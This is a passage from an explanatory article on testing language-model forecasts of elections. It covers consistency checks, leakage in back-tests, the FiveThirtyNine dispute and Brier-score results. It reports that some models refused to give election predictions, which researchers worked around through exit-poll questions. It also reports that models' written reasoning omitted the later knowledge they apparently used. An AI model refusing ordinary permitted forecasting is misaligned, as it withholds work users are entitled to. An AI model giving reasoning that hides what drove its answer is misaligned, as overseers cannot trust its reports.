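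At least one forecasting system has done more than copy market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested its system on heavily traded markets, where the market price was slightly more accurate than the system. The paper then fitted the best weighted average of the two, which gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight. This average was more accurate than either the system or the market alone, which could not have happened if the system had only repeated prices.

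Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, studied how to show a model the market price without the model simply copying it or revising it carelessly. They used 856 contracts from the prediction market Kalshi, each of which paid out if a company's managers said a particular word during an earnings call. The model, GPT-5.1, could read news about the company and the transcript of its previous call. In one version of the prompt, the researchers included the price as one more piece of information. In the other, which they call market-conditioned prompting, they told the model to start from the price and revise it based on the text.

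| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no supporting text | 0.2635 |
| Model with news | 0.2372 |
| Model with news and the previous transcript | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price as plain text | 0.1674 |
| The same, with an instruction to start from the price and update | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Giving the model news alone improved its forecasts modestly, and giving it the market price improved them more. But a model given the price as plain text still did considerably worse than the price itself, so it was moving away from the market in the wrong places. Telling the model to start from the price closed most of that gap. Even then, it beat the market only after Kim and colleagues moved its forecasts most of the way back to the price, and the final advantage was just 0.001.

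The model and the market favoured different outcomes on 70 of the contracts. Where the price was between 50 and 70 cents, the model's forecast was closer to the result in 22 of 38 cases. Where it was above 70 cents, the market was closer in 13 of 14. These samples are small, and the contracts came from only 70 conference calls. A language model is also better suited to predicting which words a manager will use than how a state will vote.

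Language models may have even less room to improve on heavily traded election markets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* found that the models corrected market and crowd forecasts less where more people had taken part. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a chatbot given news articles is more likely to improve on the forecast for a little-noticed state race than on the forecast for control of the Senate.

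## Checking whether the numbers are consistent and repeatable

Nobody can score an election forecast until the result is in, but some errors are visible much earlier. If a chatbot gives the incumbent in the governor's race a 62% chance of winning and, in a separate chat, a 50% chance of not winning, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Anyone can look for such errors by asking a few more questions and checking that:

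- all the candidates' chances add up to 100%;
- "A wins" and "A does not win" add up to 100%;
- A's chance of winning the general election fits A's chance of winning the nomination;
- the same question gets about the same answer when someone asks it again;
- the answer stays the same when someone reorders the names, rewords the question or mentions their own party;
- the answer moves over time only as the news warrants.

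### Three candidates with a total of 115%

Suppose someone asks about three candidates for a Senate seat in three separate chats and gets 55% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C, which add up to 115%. Anyone who bought three bets at those prices, each paying $1 if its candidate won, would spend $1.15 and collect $1 whoever won, losing 15 cents.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they fit a single probability distribution. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of bets. Here that profit is 5 cents, because a dollar bet against each of the three candidates earns 15 cents in total. The smallest correction that makes the probabilities consistent is also 5 points, since taking 5 points off each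 candidate brings the total to 100%.

The more familiar repair is to divide each number by 1.15:

| Candidate | Asked separately | Rescaled | 5 points off each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 48% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Total | 115% | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling makes the numbers add up to 100%, but it doesn't show that any of them is right. The three original numbers are 15 points too high in total, and the total alone can't show which ones are wrong. If the chatbot was right about B and C, then A's chance is 40%, the same as B's. Rescaling can even make the forecast worse. If A wins, the sum of the three squared errors is 0.42 after rescaling, compared with 0.40 before. Subtracting 5 points from each number instead would lower that sum whoever wins, but only by 0.0075.

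People are known to give probabilities that total more than 100%. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, but their probabilities for three or more possibilities that together cover every outcome add up to more. Presumably someone who considers one candidate at a time thinks of reasons that candidate might win and gives less thought to each rival.

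Recent language models also have trouble with totals. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecasting system that combined GPT-5.1 with web search, using questions published between May and July 2026. They generated related questions for each one and had the system forecast them separately. On questions from prediction markets, totals for an event and its opposite missed 100% by 28 points, and totals for three or more outcomes missed by 35 points. (These are root-mean-square figures, so a few very bad misses count heavily.)

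Asking about all the candidates in one chat makes a model's probabilities mostly consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether three models' answers followed basic rules of probability. In separate chats, answers to related questions broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the failure rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. But separate chats are the harder test, because a model with its earlier answers in the chat can make the next one fit without any more information about the race.

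### Opposites, margins and nominations

The opposite of "A wins" is "A does not win". "A loses" may leave out the possibility that A withdraws, so the probabilities of "A wins" and "A loses" may fail to add up to 100% without being inconsistent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind. A model failed on a pair of opposite outcomes if its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

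A candidate who wins by at least 5 points has also won by at least 1 point, so the larger margin can't be more likely. Yuan, Alur and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the smaller margin at 40% and the larger at 50%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, and it improves both numbers if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first number wrong when it had been right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the live forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, scores models on this rule and on whether the probabilities of competing outcomes add up correctly.

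Nominations allow a more demanding check. Leaving aside independent runs,

chance of becoming president = chance of nomination × chance of winning if nominated.

A candidate with a 40% chance of winning the nomination and a 55% chance of winning the general election if nominated should have a 22% chance of becoming president. If a chatbot gives 30% instead, its answers are inconsistent, because 30% would require a 75% chance of winning if nominated. On questions with this structure, o1-mini failed the consistency check on 41% of the market-based question sets and 66% of the news-based ones.

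Inconsistency on this check also seems to be more closely related to accuracy than inconsistency on simple opposites. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, it correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for market questions and 0.71 for news questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for simple opposites. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

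### Asking again and asking differently

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so getting 60% on a second run instead of 62% is not a concern. But if ten runs range from 50% to 75%, the user should report the range or the average rather than the first number. Users of FiveThirtyNine, a purpose-built forecasting bot from 2024, found this problem when they reran its questions.

Repeatable answers can still be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B about ranges of future stock returns, and 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. Yet in one case it gave 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but 81.67% for the two together. Averaging several runs helps little when they all make the same error. Averaging ten runs of Yuan, Alur and colleagues' system helped more, perhaps because each run could find different articles.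 It improved the Brier score by 6.6% over a single run and made the errors in totals 42% smaller.

A model's probability can also change with the wording of the question. In Paleka and colleagues' test, o1-mini gave clearly different probabilities to two versions of the same question more than half the time. An easy way to test whether the order of the candidates' names matters is to swap them. Andrews and Sarkar did the equivalent with stocks, asking each question about a pair twice with the labels A and B exchanged.

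Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to their requests. Most of these made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent with one another, even remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Consistency fell most when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of "around 70%". Adding a real news headline about the company also made the answers much less consistent. A headline is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with one another. Pasting in election articles may have the same effect, though they tested only stock returns.

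### Movement over time

A good forecast changes when there is news, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will change. Suppose a chatbot gives the incumbent a 62% chance today, and we have good reason to expect that its answer next week will average 70%. That reason is already known, so today's answer should already be 70%.

Statisticians call a sequence with no predictable drift a *martingale*. Gelman (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, states the condition as follows: if X(t) is the forecast at time t, then

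E(X(t + s)) = X(t),

where E is the average over everything that might happen next, given what is known at time t. For example, suppose the incumbent has a 60% chance of doing well in a debate, and would have a 70% chance of winning after a good debate and 50% after a bad one. The forecast before the debate should be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62%. A user can put these questions to a chatbot without waiting for the debate. When Paleka and colleagues tested this rule, o1-mini failed a little under half the time.

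Gelman adds that a swing from 90% to 10% is possible but should be very unlikely. If a sound forecaster gives each of 100 candidates a 90% chance, about ten will lose. About nine in ten of those who fall to 10% will lose, so at most about 11 of the 100 can fall that far without producing too many losers. By the same reasoning, at most about one in 81 should fall to 10% and then climb back to 90%. One such swing proves little, but a method that produces them regularly gives probabilities that are too extreme.

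A common cause of overconfidence is treating today's lead as the final one. Gelman's model for The Economist includes a standard deviation for how much national opinion may move before the vote, and he warns that opinion could move enough to make the model's early forecasts overconfident. A chatbot makes a similar mistake if it reads a week of good headlines in July and answers as if the vote were tomorrow.

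Small random movements can also add up to more change than a consistent forecast should show. If a forecast has no predictable drift (the martingale condition), the squares of all its changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For 62%, this is about 0.24. Suppose nothing happens in the race, but each day a chatbot answers 57% or 67% at random. The average squared daily change is 0.005, so after 100 days the total is about 0.5, twice what it should be. Someone who charts a chatbot's daily answers can reduce this noise by averaging several runs each day. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model's successive answers, where there is no outside news to justify a systematic shift.

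A forecast can also move too little in response to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human forecasters' average. The models often moved in the right direction but much less than the humans did. These were small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so current chatbots may behave differently. Some of the larger models that Karkar and Chopra tested overreacted, reversing correct answers after reading a few headlines.

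### Twelve models during the 2024 campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put many of these questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, 12,606 in total. Some versions added an instruction such as "Please cite your sources" or a statement such as "I am a Democrat". Eight models had no internet access. The other four were a Perplexity model with built-in search and versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to which the researchers had added a search tool. All the models date from before July 2024, and the researchers queried them through programming interfaces, so the companies' chatbots may have answered differently.

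Many models refused to predict the winner. When asked for vote percentages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically apologised and said it could not predict future elections. Cen and colleagues measured refusals on different questions, such as which candidate was the "most trustworthy" or "most divisive". For every adjective, the models avoided choosing one of the three candidates more than 40% of the time, by the researchers' approximate measure. GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus refused most often, and Perplexity refused least often. Refusals seem to be less of an obstacle now, since all ten chatbots in Wheeler's 2026 test gave probabilities.

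The researchers got around the refusals by asking the models to predict exit polls. For each exit-poll question, a model estimated the answers of all voters and, separately, of people who voted for Kamala Harris, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. (The researchers kept Biden in after he withdrew, so that they could compare answers over the whole period.) These estimates imply how many voters each candidate has. Suppose, with only Harris and Trump in the race, a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters, 70% of Trump voters and 52% of all voters expect life to get worse for the next generation. If *h* is Harris's share of the vote, then

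30*h* + 70(1 − *h*) = 52,

which gives *h* = 0.45. The model has implied that Trump wins by 55% to 45%, even if it refuses to say so.

Some answers did not fit any mixture of the voter groups. If the model's estimate had been that 75% of all voters expect life to get worse, no mixture of the two groups could produce that figure, because any average of 30 and 70 lies between them. GPT-4o made this kind of error when its estimate of how many voters expect life to get better was lower for the whole electorate than for Harris voters, Trump voters or Biden voters. Cen and colleagues looked for the mixture that best fitted the answers from all the days up to the election, and left out questions for which they found none.

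The implied winner also changed with the question, which is inconsistent because the questions concerned the same electorate. GPT-4o's answers about issues such as education, immigration and climate change tended to imply more Harris voters, while its answers about the federal government, the next generation and the candidates themselves tended to imply more Trump voters.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers did not come from one consistent picture of the electorate, but the method magnifies small errors. If a model expects 48% of Harris voters and 52% of Trump voters to give some answer, a one-point change in its estimate for all voters moves Harris's implied share by 25 points. The result is also only a share of the national vote, so it doesn't measure how certain the model was or predict who would win the electoral college.

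Cen and colleagues tested whether a user's identity affects models' answers by comparing the text of answers to users who stated a party, an ethnicity or a gender. Every model's answers varied, Gemini 1.0 Pro's the most and GPT-4's generally the least. GPT-4o's answers changed a lot when the user stated a party. When the user said they were a Republican, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the healthcare debate mainly through Republican priorities. The analysis left out the prediction and exit-poll questions, so it doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans would have received different odds. A user can check this by asking for a percentage with and without stating a party.

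The daily record also showed changes that no company had announced. The models without internet access gave varying answers even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Sudden, lasting shifts also occurred on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift, in GPT-4o, coincided with OpenAI's switch to a new version. The researchers could not explain the 3 September shift, which affected several GPT and Claude models, particularly on predictions and exit polls. A model update seems unlikely to have caused it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they were using a fixed version. The surrounding software, possibly their own, may have changed.

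Most of the changes were mild. After 3 September, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in slightly different words. But a similar shift in a chart of daily win probabilities could easily be mistaken for a change in the race. To guard against this, Cen and colleagues included questions that campaign news should not affect, such as how parties nominate their candidates. They also published all the answers, which a later study used to test predictions of the candidates' favourability.

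### What passing the checks proves

A forecast must be consistent to be coherent, but consistency does not make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the checks for opposites, rewording and predictable drift. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but will lose a great deal of money because he is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

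More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and found a correlation of 0.91 between their rankings for consistency and accuracy. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. The profit a bettor could guarantee against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of bets for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

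Making a forecaster more consistent is therefore no sure way to make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting their GPT-5.1 system's forecasts:

| Adjustment | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in errors in totals |
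|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model revise the forecasts, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Recalibrate each number separately (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% |
| Have a specially trained model revise them, using the reasoning behind related forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained language model's totals had no errors, but its forecasts were less accurate than the inconsistent ones it started from. The specially trained model had the best Brier score, even though it left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain seems to have come from evidence the system gathered while answering related questions, which a user who only rescales three percentages doesn't look at.

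## Testing on past elections without letting the answer leak

A chatbot that passes every consistency check may still forecast poorly, so testers also need to compare its percentages with election results. The quickest way is to use past elections, which forecasters call *back-testing*. For example, a tester could paste in articles from October 2024, ask for Donald Trump's chance of winning, and score the answer immediately. Back-testing can cover dozens of elections in a day, whereas a live test has to wait for each vote.

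If the chatbot gives Trump 80%, the tester can't tell from that number alone whether it judged the articles well or drew on thousands of pages about his victory in its training data. *Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be predicting it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the result can also leak through the articles, the search engine that found them and the choice of question.

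### Results the model remembers

Language models memorize facts far more obscure than who won an election. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o only the name of an economic series and a date. The model recalled the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on some days, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Bradshaw and colleagues' model had similarly memorized the 2020 state results.

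Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that once a model has seen an outcome, its output can't show how well it would have forecast that outcome. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from a lack of skill or from imitating someone who doesn't know the result. Failing to get the result from a model doesn't show that the model lacks it, because a differently worded prompt might produce it.

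Memory can also affect how a model reads old articles. In an example from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, a model trained only on earlier text might call a 2007 article about housing optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 crash might call it negative. Similarly, a model asked to summarize election coverage from October 2016 may give extra space to a story about discontent in Michigan, because it was trained on text that explains why Michigan mattered. A forecast based on that summary contains hindsight, even if a different model makes the forecast.

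### Training cutoffs that aren't exact

Testing a model only on elections held after its *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, may not fully prevent leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that it has seen nothing later. A published cutoff may also describe only the first stage of training, with newer material added afterwards.

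GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked one version when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it didn't identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past the official cutoff, but the model could have guessed the day because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

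Companies also add hidden instructions to their chatbots. Claude's reportedly stated that Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Anyone who tested that chatbot on the 2024 election would have been asking it a question that its instructions already answered.

Researchers can also set the dividing date too early. In their Polymarket benchmark, Li, Li and Cong count questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as "post-cutoff", but their own table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. Scores were similar before and after that date. A model's release date is a safer dividing date because its original training data can't include anything that happened later.

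### Old articles with new information

In a test on a past election, a forecasting system that searches the web must be limited to pages from before the vote, and date filters don't do this reliably. Publishers edit pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show current material beside old text. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, with results limited to January through September of that year. One result dated January mentioned the prize. Similarly, an October profile of a candidate might have a sidebar that calls her the governor-elect.

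Even a page that nobody has edited can leak information, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned mostly general pages about the date. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they can only infer the cause here. The same thing can happen without a search engine, since a tester who knows that the challenger won may unintentionally choose articles that took the challenger seriously.

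Removing every page that mentions later events creates a different bias. Suppose a newspaper reported that a candidate was about to withdraw, then corrected the article after the election. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version. Deleting the page removes that misleading report from the model's input, which makes its forecast look better than it would have been.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

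Suppose a tester in 2025 gives a model a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can only know the answer already if it is "no". A model that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way.

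Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. To measure the problem, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, while random guessing would get 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach got only 55% and 59%.

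The question "Who will win the governor's race?" leaks less about the answer, because the election was already scheduled and someone had to win. The choice of races can still leak information. If a tester picks the contests that people remember, upsets will be overrepresented, and a model can score better by giving favourites lower probabilities. Including every race for the same office avoids this.

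### Telling the model to forget

Many researchers have tried to solve the memory problem with instructions such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

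The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress, which would make elections a particularly bad subject for this method.

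Li, Wang and colleagues used human forecasts from each question's first two weeks to check whether the newer questions were harder. The humans did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two performed about equally on questions that neither could have seen. This is strong evidence that most of the models' advantage on older questions came from memory.

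Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When the models had to explain their forecasts under the instruction, about 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though slightly fewer of their explanations mentioned later events. In one example, a model gives a base rate of 10–20% for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024 and then answers 4%. There was no ceasefire. This example proves little by itself, because a careful forecaster could also have said 4%, so Li, Wang and colleagues rely on scores instead of explanations.

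Lopez-Lira and colleagues got an even clearer result with GPT-4o. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those between 2010 and its training cutoff. After the training cutoff it was right for only 40%, though few such quarters had passed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found a similar contrast with inflation. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's forecasts matched standard benchmarks when a prompt simulated a past date, but were largely inaccurate when the researchers collected them in real time.

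### Hiding the names and dates

A tester can try to stop a model from recognizing the election instead of asking it to forget, but it is difficult to remove enough identifying detail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's earnings call with all names, numbers, places and dates masked, and it identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) showed a current model, gpt-6-luna, undated snapshots of the economy from 147 months, and the model named the exact month 81% of the time. It would have little trouble recognizing the election in an article about an unnamed former president running against an unnamed vice president.

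Recognizing the period doesn't prove that a model used what it remembered. The same paper argues that its forecasts of consumer confidence did not come from memory, because they did not repeat the errors the model made when asked to recall the figures directly. Its system also beat a no-change forecast by more in months the model could not recall. These checks are sensible, but they can't fully answer Lopez-Lira and colleagues' objection that memory may affect a forecast in ways a particular test misses.

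Changing the date is another way to look for leakage. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models the same economic statistics with either the real date or a false one. With statistics from November 2008, every model's forecasts were lower under the real date, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned later events. Researchers could run the same test on an election by labeling a set of 2016 polls with an invented year. But a real date also carries legitimate information. Anyone forecasting in November 2008 knew about the financial crisis, so we should expect a lower forecast even without leakage.

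### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called it "superhuman" in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* and offered it as a reply to Nate Silver, who had said AI was 15 or 20 years from that level.

The bot was GPT-4o with a long prompt and a search engine. When asked whether Trump would win the 2024 election, it wrote search queries and collected news and opinion articles. It summarized the key facts, listed reasons for and against a Trump victory, and weighed each one. It then adjusted for the negativity and sensationalism of news, wrote a tentative probability, checked it, and gave a final answer of 52%.

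The claim that FiveThirtyNine was superhuman rested on a back-test of 177 Metaculus questions. FiveThirtyNine's makers relied on GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and restricted the search to articles from before a certain date. FiveThirtyNine was 87.7% accurate, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate, a difference of about one question.

Critics found problems within days. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one commenter tried the makers' own example, a possible Israeli attack on Iran, with Google's date filter set to October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. Gwern Branwen added that even unedited articles would leak information, because those that had correctly predicted an event would rank higher after it happened. Others complained that the makers had hardly explained how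 they chose the 177 questions, and that some of the crowds might have been too small to be a strong benchmark.

One of the makers, posting as AdamK, replied that the system had stronger safeguards than critics assumed. The commenter who had found the updated article then read the code and confirmed that it checked for tags showing when a page was last edited, but he doubted that such tags were reliable. According to Paleka and colleagues, the makers also filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. The announcement had defined "superhuman" as about as accurate as a crowd of experienced forecasters, and had said that the bot was worse than humans in some respects.

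The most damaging evidence came from Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system. He ran the makers' code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023, and the system's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o's knowledge included Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question.

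*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot had scored 0.0999 on the original questions and the crowd 0.0952. Both scores were worse on Halawi's questions, so those were probably harder, but the bot also went from nearly level with the crowd to well behind it. Leakage would explain the wider gap, but so would a bot that is bad at hard questions. Another commenter wanted someone to check the rerun before trusting it.

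The bot had a better Brier score than the crowd on the original questions only after recalibration, which lowered it to 0.0934. FutureSearch's *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting* asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same treatment. (FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared a conflict of interest.)

Accuracy was also the wrong thing to measure. It normally means the share of questions on which a forecaster gave the actual outcome more than 50%, so it ignores how much more. Suppose three forecasters pick the same favourites and 87% of those favourites win:

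| Probability given to every favourite | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 87% | 0.24 |
| 87% | 87% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 87% | 0.13 |

Only the second of the three is calibrated. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a 52% probability.

The 52% forecast for Trump was made before the vote, so the result could not have leaked into it. But it was not very stable. One user ran the ready-made question three times and got 53%, 55% and 47%. The first answer seemed to assume that Trump was running against Biden, who had withdrawn in July. The makers had warned that the bot would make this mistake unless the articles corrected it. Since Trump won, a 52% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.23 and a 47% forecast gets 0.28, both close to the 0.25 for a coin flip.

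A representative of Metaculus invited FiveThirtyNine's makers to enter the bot in its live tournament, where leakage could not occur. Forecasting systems have improved greatly since then, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued in July 2026 that they had reached the level of the best humans. But FiveThirtyNine's back-test was poor evidence that the bot had reached that level in 2024.

### Ways to keep the result out

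The easiest sound option is to use **elections after the model's cutoff**, with web search turned off. The US midterms of November 2026 are suitable for many current models. Gpt-6-luna, for example, misdated economic snapshots from August and September 2026 by four months, which suggests that its training data ends before the vote. A gap of a few months between the cutoff and the election protects against an inaccurate cutoff date. The main drawback is that few elections qualify, especially for the newest models. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves less time to test each one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a small sample from after the cutoff is not enough to distinguish skill from undetected memory.

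If the model needs news, the tester can supply archived articles with verified dates. The articles must be copies saved at the time, and polling averages must be the figures published that day, not later revisions. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching the archive with an older or very simple method that only matches words, since a modern search engine may rank pages with hindsight. The results will be less relevant, so the test may underrate a system that normally uses a better search engine. An archive also can't remove what the model remembers from training, so it fully prevents leakage only for elections after the training cutoff. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that every study list any ways the answer could still leak.

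Researchers can avoid the memory problem by using models trained only on older text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a family of models with successive fixed cutoffs to test whether they do better on outcomes that their training data could have contained. Researchers could similarly forecast the 2016 election with a model trained on nothing written after 2015. But the result might not hold for a chatbot trained differently and on much more text. The comparison also needs a lot of data. *Reading or Remembering?* found too few varied outcomes within a single year to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters, and national elections happen much less often than once a quarter.

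The remaining option is to collect forecasts before the vote. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic statistics by asking models for each figure before its official release. The tester can allow unrestricted web search and doesn't have to trust a published cutoff. But the tester has to wait for the result and may not discover a mistake in the prompt until November, when the developer may already have replaced the model. The model may also have copied its number from a prediction market, so Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

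## What tests on resolved questions show about calibration

Researchers have scored language models on thousands of resolved questions, though few concern elections. Models given only the question barely improve on giving every question the same probability, and they are overconfident when they give high probabilities. Models also given news and a market price do much better, and the best forecasting systems now perform about as well as professional forecasters.

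### Models that see only the question

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a test using 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 that Polymarket had resolved since 2021. They gave each question as a bare prompt, with no news or market price, to four Claude models and two smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024. The rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025, which the researchers treat as after the training cutoff.

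| Model | Brier score, older questions | Brier score, newer questions | Newer politics questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

On the newer questions, a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216. The Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033, a small improvement but too large to be luck with this many questions. The larger Qwen model was indistinguishable from the constant forecast, and the smaller one was clearly worse.

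Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows where the Claude models fell short. On the newer questions, Opus had a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. Its stated probabilities typically missed the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012). Perfect recalibration would remove that error but lower the score only to 0.181. The larger problem was resolution, because without news Opus mostly couldn't tell which events would happen. Its resolution was about a sixth of the 0.215 that a forecaster who knew every answer would have had.

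Newer models were no better at this. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 did slightly but detectably worse than Opus 4.1. The Claude models also made many of the same mistakes. On the newer questions, the average correlation between two Claude models' errors was 0.75, so averaging the answers of four Claude models is equivalent to averaging far fewer than four independent estimates.

All six models did worse on the older questions, where we would expect better scores if memory had helped them. Li and colleagues conclude that the training cutoff made little difference overall. That may be right, but the newer questions also seem to have been easier, since the uncertainty term fell from 0.233 to 0.215 and the Qwen models, which have a much earlier cutoff, improved about as much as the Claude models.

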